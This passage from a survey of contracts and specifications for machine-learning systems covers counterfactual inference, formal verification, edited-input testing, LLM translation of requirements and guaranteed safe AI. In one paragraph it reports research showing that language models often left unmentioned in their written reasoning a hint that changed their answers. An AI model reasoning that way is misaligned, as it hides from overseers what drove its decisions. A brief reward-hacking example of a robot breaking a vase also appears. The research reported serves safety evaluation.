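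Stability leaves only one answer when there are two possible outcomes, but stable models can disagree when there are three or more. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example. A process could have moved to states 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moved to state 1. From a different starting point, it would have moved to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. Without further assumptions, the probability that it would have reached state 2 from there, given what happened, can be anything from 0 to 1. Gumbel-max gives 0.65. Lally and colleagues find the increase from 0.6 odd, because state 2 was possible in the real run and didn't occur, which is hardly a reason to think it more likely. They add an assumption that rules out such increases, which makes the probability exactly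 0.6.

In general they replace the single number with an interval that covers every causal model consistent with the process. If the observed outcome had probability p, and the outcome in question has probability q under the new action, its counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (q − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, q/p)

if nobody assumes anything more. For the robot, this gives 83% to 100% for passing the first person and 75% to 100% for the second, so between 62.5% and 100% for both. The formula with the 70% threshold, which was true under Gumbel-max, is now undecided. The interval is wider than the 75% to 83% spanned by the two models because it allows the mechanism to differ from one step to the next.

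Formulas like this matter because the general method has to consider every possible response pattern, and a grid with 16 squares and 4 actions has 16⁶⁴ of them, or about 10⁷⁷. With the formulas, building the whole set of intervals for a small grid took 0.26 seconds, while sampling for Gumbel-max took 56 seconds. Even with both assumptions, the intervals averaged 0.08 wide in a grid with little randomness, but 0.55 in a much noisier one, which is usually too wide to tell whether a contract is met.

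Lally and colleagues then choose the policy with the best worst case over the intervals. On a simulated sepsis patient, its average worst-case score was 1,660, against −85 for the policy based on Gumbel-max. The comparison favours their policy because it maximises that score, but it still shows how much a developer can lose by trusting one model.

The transition probabilities are also estimated from data, so *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) widens the intervals to cover estimation error. In one grid, the true value of a policy was 333. The average bounds were 183 and 398 with 10,000 recorded runs, and 241 and 389 with a million. Perfect knowledge of the probabilities would give 249 and 387, so nearly all the width that remains with a million runs comes from not knowing the causal model.

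The 2026 method also finds the smallest number of action changes that would have guaranteed a better expected result under every model in the intervals. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire on most paths but never reached the goal, while changing two would have reached the goal on over 60% of paths. Methods based on Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed, so an investigator who relied on them might blame one decision when correcting it would not have been enough.

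### Closest worlds instead of probabilities

An older account of counterfactuals, by the philosopher David Lewis, relies on similarity between possible worlds rather than on equations or probabilities. "If A had been true, B would have been true" holds if B is true in the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) applies this account to traces. In one of its examples, one trace is closer to the real trace than another if the actions it changes are a subset of those the other changes.

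In the example's real trace, a lift goes up and down between the bottom and middle floors for ever. If it had gone up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor, wherever the change occurred. However, the statement "if it had gone up twice in a row, it would have been at the top after two steps" should be false, since the two moves could have come later. Lewis's definition makes it true because he assumed that any two worlds can be ranked by their similarity to the real one. A trace that changes the second move and one that changes the fourth can't be ranked against each other, and under his formula the statement is true if it holds for either trace. Finkbeiner and Siber added a version of "would" that requires the statement to hold for every such trace, and a matching version of "might".

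Sometimes there is no closest trace. For example, there is none for "if the lift had eventually gone only down, it would have stayed at the bottom", because however late the lift starts going only down, a trace in which it starts later is closer to the real one. The definitions cover such endless sequences of ever-closer traces. A computer can always decide whether a formula holds on a trace that ends in a repeating loop, provided the rules of the system and the similarity relation can be written in the same logic, but the worst-case computing time grows extremely fast with the complexity of the formula.

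For the robot in the corridor, this logic gives a coarser answer. If only changes of speed count towards the distance between traces, the closest traces with a slow robot include some with a collision and some without. It is therefore true that the slow robot "might" have avoided the collision, but false that it "would" have. The logic suits a supplier who knows what can happen but not how often. The engineer must still choose what counts as similar, which affects the result much as the choice of causal model does in PCFTL.

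### Edited inputs as tests and training data

Most developers who use counterfactuals edit the input directly instead of using formal logic. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues did this in 2020 with contrast sets. Experts made small changes to test examples from ten language datasets, usually so that the right answer changed, such as turning "two dogs" into "three dogs" in a description of a picture. Models' scores fell by up to 25 percentage points on the edited examples. On a task of matching sentences to pairs of photographs, one model was right about 76% of the original examples and 61% of the edited ones, and it got every example right in only 30% of the sets.

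CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published the same year, organises such tests like a software engineer's checklist. Some tests use simple cases with known answers. Others edit an input in a way that should either leave the answer unchanged or move it in a known direction. Changing the place name in a tweet about an airline shouldn't affect whether the tweet is a complaint, but it changed the output of Google's commercial service in about 21% of cases and Microsoft's in 7%. Each test that edits an input is a small contract comparing two runs, both of which the developer can execute.

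Edits can also supply training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) paid people to rewrite film reviews with as few changes as possible so that a positive review became negative, or the reverse. They trained a simple word-based classifier on different mixtures:

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80% | 51% |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58% | 91% |
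| Both | 84% | 87% |

The classifier trained on original reviews had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. The rewriters kept such words but reversed each review's verdict, which broke the association. Doubling the number of original reviews instead of adding rewritten ones raised accuracy on rewritten reviews only to about 54%.

The benefit doesn't always carry over to other data. Huang, Liu and Bowman found in 2020 that similar rewriting didn't improve generalisation when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Joshi and He explained in 2022 how this can happen. If the editors reverse reviews only by inserting "not" or swapping an adjective, the model learns to rely on those changes and may fail to use other reliable signs.

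In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions, Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) used a method called CoDA to make new records by recombining old ones. A robot arm and a block don't affect each other while they are apart, so the arm's movement in one record and the block's in another can form a third record that obeys the same physics. The method has to check after each swap that the two are still apart, because the arm's new position may be where the block is. A thousand records give up to a million combinations. Pitis, Creager and Garg reported better learning both from fixed sets of recordings and on a simulated pushing task.

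### Tests on language models

Testers can easily run a language model twice, with and without an edit to the prompt, and the comparison can reveal things that a single transcript doesn't show. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, someone reading only the transcript would have seen a plausible argument and no sign that the hint mattered.

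The result of such a test can depend on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applications and changed only the details that signalled race or sex. With simple prompts, telling the models to avoid bias worked. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company description and a request to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Models tested only with the simple prompts would have appeared to meet a contract that they broke in more realistic conditions.

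Random word choice is another difficulty, because two replies from a model may differ by chance. Testers can run each version many times and compare frequencies, but to learn what would have happened to one particular reply, they have to reuse the same random draws. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025) did this with the Gumbel-max model, treating each word as a step. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to show that techniques that alter a model's internals to change one fact or trait also changed text that should have stayed the same.

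For a language model, the right causal model is the sampling method that the deployed software uses. Some software divides the line from 0 to 1 among the words according to their probabilities, draws a random number, and selects the word whose share contains it. Suppose words A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the number is 0.68, which selects B. An edit changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.55 and 0.35. Gumbel-max would keep B, because B has gained the most, but this software would have selected C with the same number, because B's share now ends at 0.65. Listing the words in another order could also change the result.

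### When an edit is not the counterfactual

The insurance example shows how much an edit can differ from the counterfactual it is meant to represent. Suppose a tester changes the driver's race on the form but not the car. The insurer that prices by X passes because its formula doesn't include race, even though its prices are unfair by the definition of Kusner and colleagues. The insurer that prices by X − A fails because its price moves from 2 to 3, even though its prices are fair by that definition. The edit changes A but not the taste for red cars that A influences, so it describes a person the causal model would never produce.

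The same gap exists when a tester changes the name on a CV. If the applicant had been born into another racial group, her school, address and earlier jobs might also have been different. Kusner and colleagues regard these experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, the employer's perception of it. The effect of that perception is often the right subject for a contract about the employer's behaviour, provided the contract specifies perceived race.

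An edit can also change too much. Changing a name to suggest a different race can also change the age and social class it suggests, and a language model asked to make a patient female may shorten the notes or soften their tone. To control for such changes, the tester can have the same language model rewrite the notes without changing the sex, then compare the two rewritten versions. Other edits create contradictions, such as a woman with prostate cancer, and the tested model's response to a contradiction reveals little about how it treats women. In medicine, the correct dose may depend on sex, in which case a contract that requires the same answer for both versions would require a wrong dose for at least one of them.

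## Writing a contract that says what is meant

A proof, a monitor or a counterfactual test can only check a contract that somebody has written down. Three lines were enough for a sorting routine's contract. But developers mostly use machine learning for tasks that nobody can define so neatly, and it isn't obvious how to write a contract for the resulting system.

### Connectedness and mousiness

Bottou illustrated the difficulty with two questions about a drawing. One is whether the drawing is connected, meaning all in one piece. People find this hard to judge when the lines wind about, but connectedness has an exact definition and a short program can check it. The program colours one black pixel red and keeps spreading the red to neighbouring black pixels. If no black pixels are left, the drawing is connected. A programmer can prove that this works for every drawing.

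The other question is whether the drawing shows a mouse. A child can answer it, but nobody has a definition of "mousiness" from which to prove a program correct. Bottou writes that machine learning "replaces the missing specification by lots of data". A compact mathematical statement of the important features of those data would be a specification. A full contract for a mouse recogniser therefore seems to need a specification, and the developer turned to machine learning because there wasn't one.

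Percy Liang discussed the same problem in his talk "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI" at the 2015 symposium *Algorithms Among Us*. In *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017) asked whether a low average error rate is the right thing to demand. Even if a system errs on only 1% of inputs, a program that searches for the highest score, or an adversary who searches for a weakness, may pick out exactly those inputs.

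One of their alternatives specifies when the model may answer and leaves the right answer undefined. The model must be correct or reply "don't know", so it answers only if every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. For example, the robot that always carried one bottle with each box used 2 units of charge per pair. Any non-negative weights for a box and a bottle that add up to 2 fit its records. For five boxes and five bottles, they all predict 10 units, so the model answers. For ten boxes and no bottles, they predict anything from 0 to 20, so it declines. Checking every rule that fits is slow, so Liang and colleagues pick two at random and decline if those two disagree.

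This contract needs no definition of a mouse, but it assumes that some rule in the family is right about everything, which is hard to believe of any family of rules for recognising mice. According to Kumar's (2016) summary in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, Liang's research project called for realistic assumptions that developers can test. Liang ended the talk by asking how to weaken the assumptions he had made in it.

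### What a partial specification can exclude

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argued that engineers may not need a full specification of the learned part. They proposed specifying the whole system, as the makers of perception contracts later did. For an emergency brake, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the requirement as

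always (the car is moving ⇒ its distance from every object is more than Δ).

This formula also separates errors that affect safety from other errors. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) showed pictures that an image network had misread in tests of such a brake. One mistake made no difference to safety and another was a hazard, but an error rate would count them equally.

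However, a car that stays parked also satisfies the formula. The same problem affects partial specifications of a network on its own. Seshia and colleagues list monotonicity as one such specification. If two loan applicants differ only in income, the model must not accept the poorer one and reject the richer. With ten income bands, there are 1,024 ways to decide which bands get a loan, and only 11 of them are monotone, one for each possible cut-off. This one-line requirement excludes almost 99% of the possible rules without defining a good borrower, but the 11 that remain include lending to everybody and lending to nobody.

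The lender has to use data to choose among those 11. The Seldonian algorithms sensibly divide the work the same way, using the contract to exclude what the developer can describe and training to settle the rest. So contracts can still work despite Bottou's point, but only where the harm is easier to define than the task, as a collision is easier to define than a pedestrian. For a system that writes text, the harm can be just as hard to define as the task, since nobody has a formula for either a misleading answer to a medical question or a good one.

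### The embedding gap

A requirement that everyone understands may still be hard to state in terms of a network's inputs. Any driver understands "If the road bends sharply to the right, never steer hard to the left", but nobody can write "the road bends sharply to the right" as a set of limits on pixel values. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. People write requirements about metres and roads, while a verifier works with the unlabelled numbers that enter and leave the network. Proofs about the two have to be joined, and engineers lack a practical method for doing so.

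Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a cross-wind. At each step a sensor reports the car's distance from the centre line, with an error of at most 0.25 metres, and the wind speed changes by at most 1. A small network receives the current and previous readings and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. Its contract is

```
steer (current reading, previous reading)
require   both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre
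ensure    output + 2 × current − previous is between −1.25 and 1.25
```

The "ensure" line keeps the car on the road. If nothing changed, the car would repeat its last sideways move, so its next position would be 2 × current − previous. The network's output and the change in the wind add to that. The contract limits the part calculated from the sensor readings and the network's output to 1.25 metres, the wind adds at most 1 metre, and the sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres. The total is at most 3 metres, which is half the width of the road.

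The network never receives metres, though. Networks learn better from numbers of a standard size, so the software first converts each reading x to n = (x + 4)/8, which lies between 0 and 1. In those terms the "ensure" line becomes

output + 16 × current − 8 × previous − 4 is between −1.25 and 1.25.

Suppose an engineer forgets to adjust the formula for the conversion, so the verifier applies the original formula to the converted numbers. A network that outputs previous − 2 × current then passes with a valid proof. If both readings are 3 metres, each converted number is 0.875, so the network moves the car back by 0.875 metres when the real contract requires more than 1.75. A change of 1 in the wind then puts the car 3.125 metres from the centre, which is off the road.

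Engineers usually write such a specification three times: for the training software, for the verifier and for the program that checks the proof about the car. They judge by eye whether the three versions agree. With the Vehicle language, they write the specification once in metres, along with the conversion, and a compiler produces the three versions from it. A road engineer who knows nothing about networks can read the original.

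This works because the conversion is a formula, but nobody has a formula for converting a street scene into the pixels a camera will record. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes replacing the missing definition with another trained network, called a specification network. For example, the contract could be that the car brakes whenever a separate network classifies an image as containing a stop sign. A verifier can check this because the driving system and the stop-sign classifier are both networks. But the definition of a stop sign is now a trained model with a weak contract of its own. The proof still succeeds if neither network has learned to recognise signs covered in snow.

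### Small changes to pixels and changes in meaning

Most contracts for image networks avoid definitions by using balls around labelled pictures. A ball measures changes in pixel values, which are a poor guide to changes in meaning. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a distant traffic light may fill a single pixel. A contract that lets any one pixel take any value, as some in the verification competition do, requires the same answer whether the light is red or green. Brightening the whole picture by 3 steps out of 255, which hardly anyone would notice, takes it outside a ball of 2 steps. Moving a striped shirt sideways by one pixel can change some values by the full 255.

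Seshia and colleagues would measure similarity between scenes instead. Let s describe a scene by such things as the positions of the cars and the angle of the sun, and let R be a program that draws it. The network f is semantically robust if

s ≈ s′ implies f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)).

Moving the shirt is now a tiny change in the description, but a red light and a green one also differ in only one detail, so somebody still has to decide what "≈" means. They called the early work on such descriptions very preliminary.

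*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) makes a different complaint about balls, that they are overfitted to the pictures at their centres and cover too little else. It proposes basing the contract on the network's internal activity. The developer records which units are typically on and off for pictures of, say, a seven, and requires the answer "seven" for every input that produces this pattern. The verifier can then cover a much broader region. However, the pattern describes what the network has learned, which may be wrong. A network that recognised digits by their colour, like the one in the test of invariant risk minimisation, could have a stable pattern for "red", and the contract would then require its mistaken answers.

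### Empty assumptions and conflicting clauses

A contract can also be true for a useless reason. Suppose the engineer with the cross-wind car wants it to steer left whenever it is more than 2 metres to the right, and writes

```
require   the input is between 0 and 1
          the input is more than 2
ensure    the car steers left
```

No number meets both conditions, so the verifier will find no counterexample for any network, including one that always steers right. Engineers say such a contract holds vacuously. This is a common mistake. In the late 1990s, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem. The remedy is to have the tool produce an input that meets the assumption before anyone trusts the proof.

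A log with no violations can be weak evidence that an agent follows a rule, because the rule may rarely have applied. Suppose an agent must get a manager's approval for any refund over $42, and 1,000 test runs show no violation. If only three runs involved such a refund, the other 997 are no evidence of whether the agent follows the rule. With three successes out of three, the agent could still be breaking the rule on up to 63% of refunds over $42, at 95% confidence.

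Unlike an empty assumption, which lets every component pass, contradictory guarantees are impossible to satisfy. Global robustness, for example, requires any two pictures that differ only slightly to get similar outputs. If "similar" means "the same label", the network must give every picture the same label. This is because anyone can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in 128 moves by changing each colour value by at most 2 steps at a time, and no move may change the label. Developers can avoid the contradiction by letting the network's confidence change gradually, or by limiting the contract to realistic pictures, which again requires them to define "realistic".

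Other conflicts arise only in particular situations, such as when the refund agent had to send an email that another contract forbade. The developer has to find these conflicts by searching for situations in which the system has no permitted action, and then decide which rule takes priority.

### Translating requirements with language models

People who know what a system should do can seldom write temporal logic, so developers increasingly use language models to translate the requirements into it, as ContrAgent and VIGIL did. The translation can be precise but state the wrong rule, as when VIGIL's version of a calendar rule left out the word "bulk".

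Measured error rates depend heavily on the task and on what counts as correct. Some of the best data come from mathematics. In 2025 Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh examined miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in both English and a formal language. Published accuracies were 97% for translating problems and 69% for proving them, which should give about 67% combined, but the researchers measured 36%. The official formal version didn't match the English one in over half of the problems, and after the researchers corrected the set, the combined accuracy rose to 70%. A high translation score can therefore partly reflect errors in the official formal versions.

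Human experts make these errors too. Chen and colleagues (2025) found errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of the formal statements experts had written for another mathematical benchmark. Company policies use much vaguer language than mathematics, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier to formalise.

A common check is back-translation, in which a model translates the formal rule back into English and a person compares the result with the original. If "ask before moving more than five meetings" comes back as "ask before moving any meeting", the reader can see that the threshold is missing. But the model may hide the mistake by correcting it in the translation, especially if it has seen the original.

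Another check is to translate the same sentence into logic several times and have a solver test whether the versions are equivalent. "After an approval, the agent may pay one refund" could mean one refund per approval or one refund ever. The readings differ on the trace approval, refund, approval, refund, and anyone in finance can judge whether that trace is acceptable, without reading any logic. Bayless and colleagues at Amazon Web Services used such cross-checks in 2025 to test statements against written policies, and reported over 99% soundness, meaning that the system almost never passed an invalid statement. This is the company's own figure, and soundness doesn't measure how many valid statements the system fails to confirm. Agreement between translations is also weaker evidence if they all come from one model, which may misread the sentence the same way every time.

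Human review helps most when people can correct small pieces. In 2023 Cosler and colleagues built a tool that shows the user how it has translated each phrase. In a test on 36 deliberately tricky sentences, the language model translated 16 correctly at the first attempt, and the number of correct translations rose to 31 after users edited the pieces. Newer models would do better at the first attempt, but the gain shows what reviewers can contribute.

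Zheng and colleagues recommend treating every specification from a language model as a candidate until engineers have checked its syntax and types, whether anything can satisfy it, which original requirement it came from, and whether it fits the system's observed behaviour. They describe a system called TARGET that applies this approach to traffic law. A language model translates each regulation into a small restricted language, and ordinary software checks the result before TARGET builds a driving test from it. These checks catch malformed and impossible rules, but a consistent, well-formed rule that differs from what the legislator meant can still get through unless a test happens to expose it or a person notices.

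### Contradictions in published behaviour documents

AI companies also publish long plain-language documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These documents specify behaviour that nobody can formalise, and they have the same defects on a larger scale.

In 2025 Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for the defects by writing over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two legitimate values, such as being helpful to a business and being fair to its customers. They sent the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the responses diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases. For OpenAI's models, frequent violations of the Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common on requests where the models disagreed sharply. The researchers found direct contradictions by examining some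 of these cases. For example, a model that has to assume good intentions and also avoid helping with harm gets no clear instruction about a request that is usually innocent but occasionally dangerous.

Other cases came from vague wording. When three language models judged whether replies complied with the Model Spec, they agreed only moderately, often because they read the same passage differently. A monitor based on such a document would be subject to the same uncertainty. The researchers designed the requests to provoke these conflicts, so the results don't show how often ordinary users run into them.

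Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' own documents, using over 100 statements about behaviour, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Here too, language models judged compliance, so some of the gap may come from how they read the text.

### Gaps that law and custom fill

Lawyers and economists have long known that contracts between people are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares these contracts with the reward functions that define a learning system's goal. Both leave things out for similar reasons. Nobody can foresee every situation, writing more clauses takes time and money, and outsiders cannot verify some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

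Adding clauses can even make the outcome worse. If a contract rewards only what is easy to measure, the agent neglects the rest. For example, call centre staff who are paid for short calls may end them before solving the customer's problem. Economists therefore sometimes recommend weaker incentives on the measurable task.

Their main example comes from Amodei and colleagues. A robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid only to carry boxes would walk round the vase. She knows that her contract has implied terms, which courts, employers and neighbours would enforce, and she would feel bad about breaking something.

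Meyer's No Hidden Clauses principle forbids implied terms. Meyer could forbid them because a sorting routine needs no information about the world beyond its inputs. A robot in an office does need such information, and its owner can't simply write the missing norms down, because they depend on context. If the robot is carrying equipment for trauma patients, breaking a vase on the way doesn't matter, unless the vase is sacred to those patients.

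Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest building systems that predict how the community would judge an action and penalise actions it would probably condemn. They offer this as a conjecture and a research programme, without experiments. Language models have since made it more practical, because they encode a great deal of information about human norms. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies on this. It explains its reasons and leaves most matters to the model's judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. But a predictor of norms is itself a trained model, and its judgement may fail in unfamiliar situations, where the written contract also has gaps.

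Song observes that a coding assistant building business software from a prose document fills each unstated point with its own default, and that nobody reviews those defaults until one fails. Song proposes a contract that the business owner approves, with numbered rules and at least one concrete scenario for each. This can help people find and close the gaps that somebody can imagine in advance.

### Guaranteed safe AI

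The most ambitious proposal for specifying an AI system's behaviour comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, Seshia among them, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want a safety case with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

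In contract terms, the world model is the assumption and the specification is the guarantee. Their scope is broader than in most of the contracts discussed so far. The world model may have to cover a power grid or a hospital, and the specification may have to cover harm to people.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong. A proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model it relies on is accurate. For the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, nobody has an accurate enough model of the human body, or could measure a body's state precisely enough to use one. When a proof is about a machine, someone also has to keep inspecting the machine to check that it still matches the proof. Dickson doubted that AI would greatly improve such modelling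 before the dangers arrived.

A safety proof depends heavily on the world model it assumes. Suppose a verifier proves that a system has at most a one-in-a-million probability of causing harm if the world model is right, and the developer is 99% sure that it is. The overall probability of harm could still be just over 1%, because the proof sets no limit on that probability if the model is wrong. Tightening the proven limit to one in a billion would barely reduce this figure.

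Supporters of the framework, including Nora Ammann, who replied to its critics in 2025, say that its guarantees were always relative to a world model, and that stating the model openly lets others challenge it. They also point out that a model need not be exact, because it can be cautious and allow for more than will really happen, as a car's stopping distance can allow for the worst brakes. They would start with limited uses rather than with all of medicine.

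A model that allows everything that might happen raises so many false alarms that it becomes useless, a problem Seshia and colleagues had already described for a car in rush-hour traffic. If any parked car may pull out at any moment, no driver on the road is provably safe. The reply is therefore convincing for machines with few and well-understood interactions, but much less so for an assistant that can talk to anyone about anything.

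Dickson's doubt about help from AI now looks half right. Language models already write proofs and verifiers that used to take experts months, as in the drone example and the 2026 competition. This reduces the work in the third part of the framework, but a proof assistant can't establish whether a model of the human body is accurate. As proofs become easier to automate, a larger share of the remaining work is in the world model and the specification.

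The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for ARIA, a British government research agency. The plan was to build mathematical languages for world models and specifications, train AI systems to produce solutions with proofs, and try the combination in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025, ARIA dropped the large grant it had planned for a new organisation to do the machine-learning research. It focused instead on the mathematical tools, because it expected general-purpose models to be able to use them.
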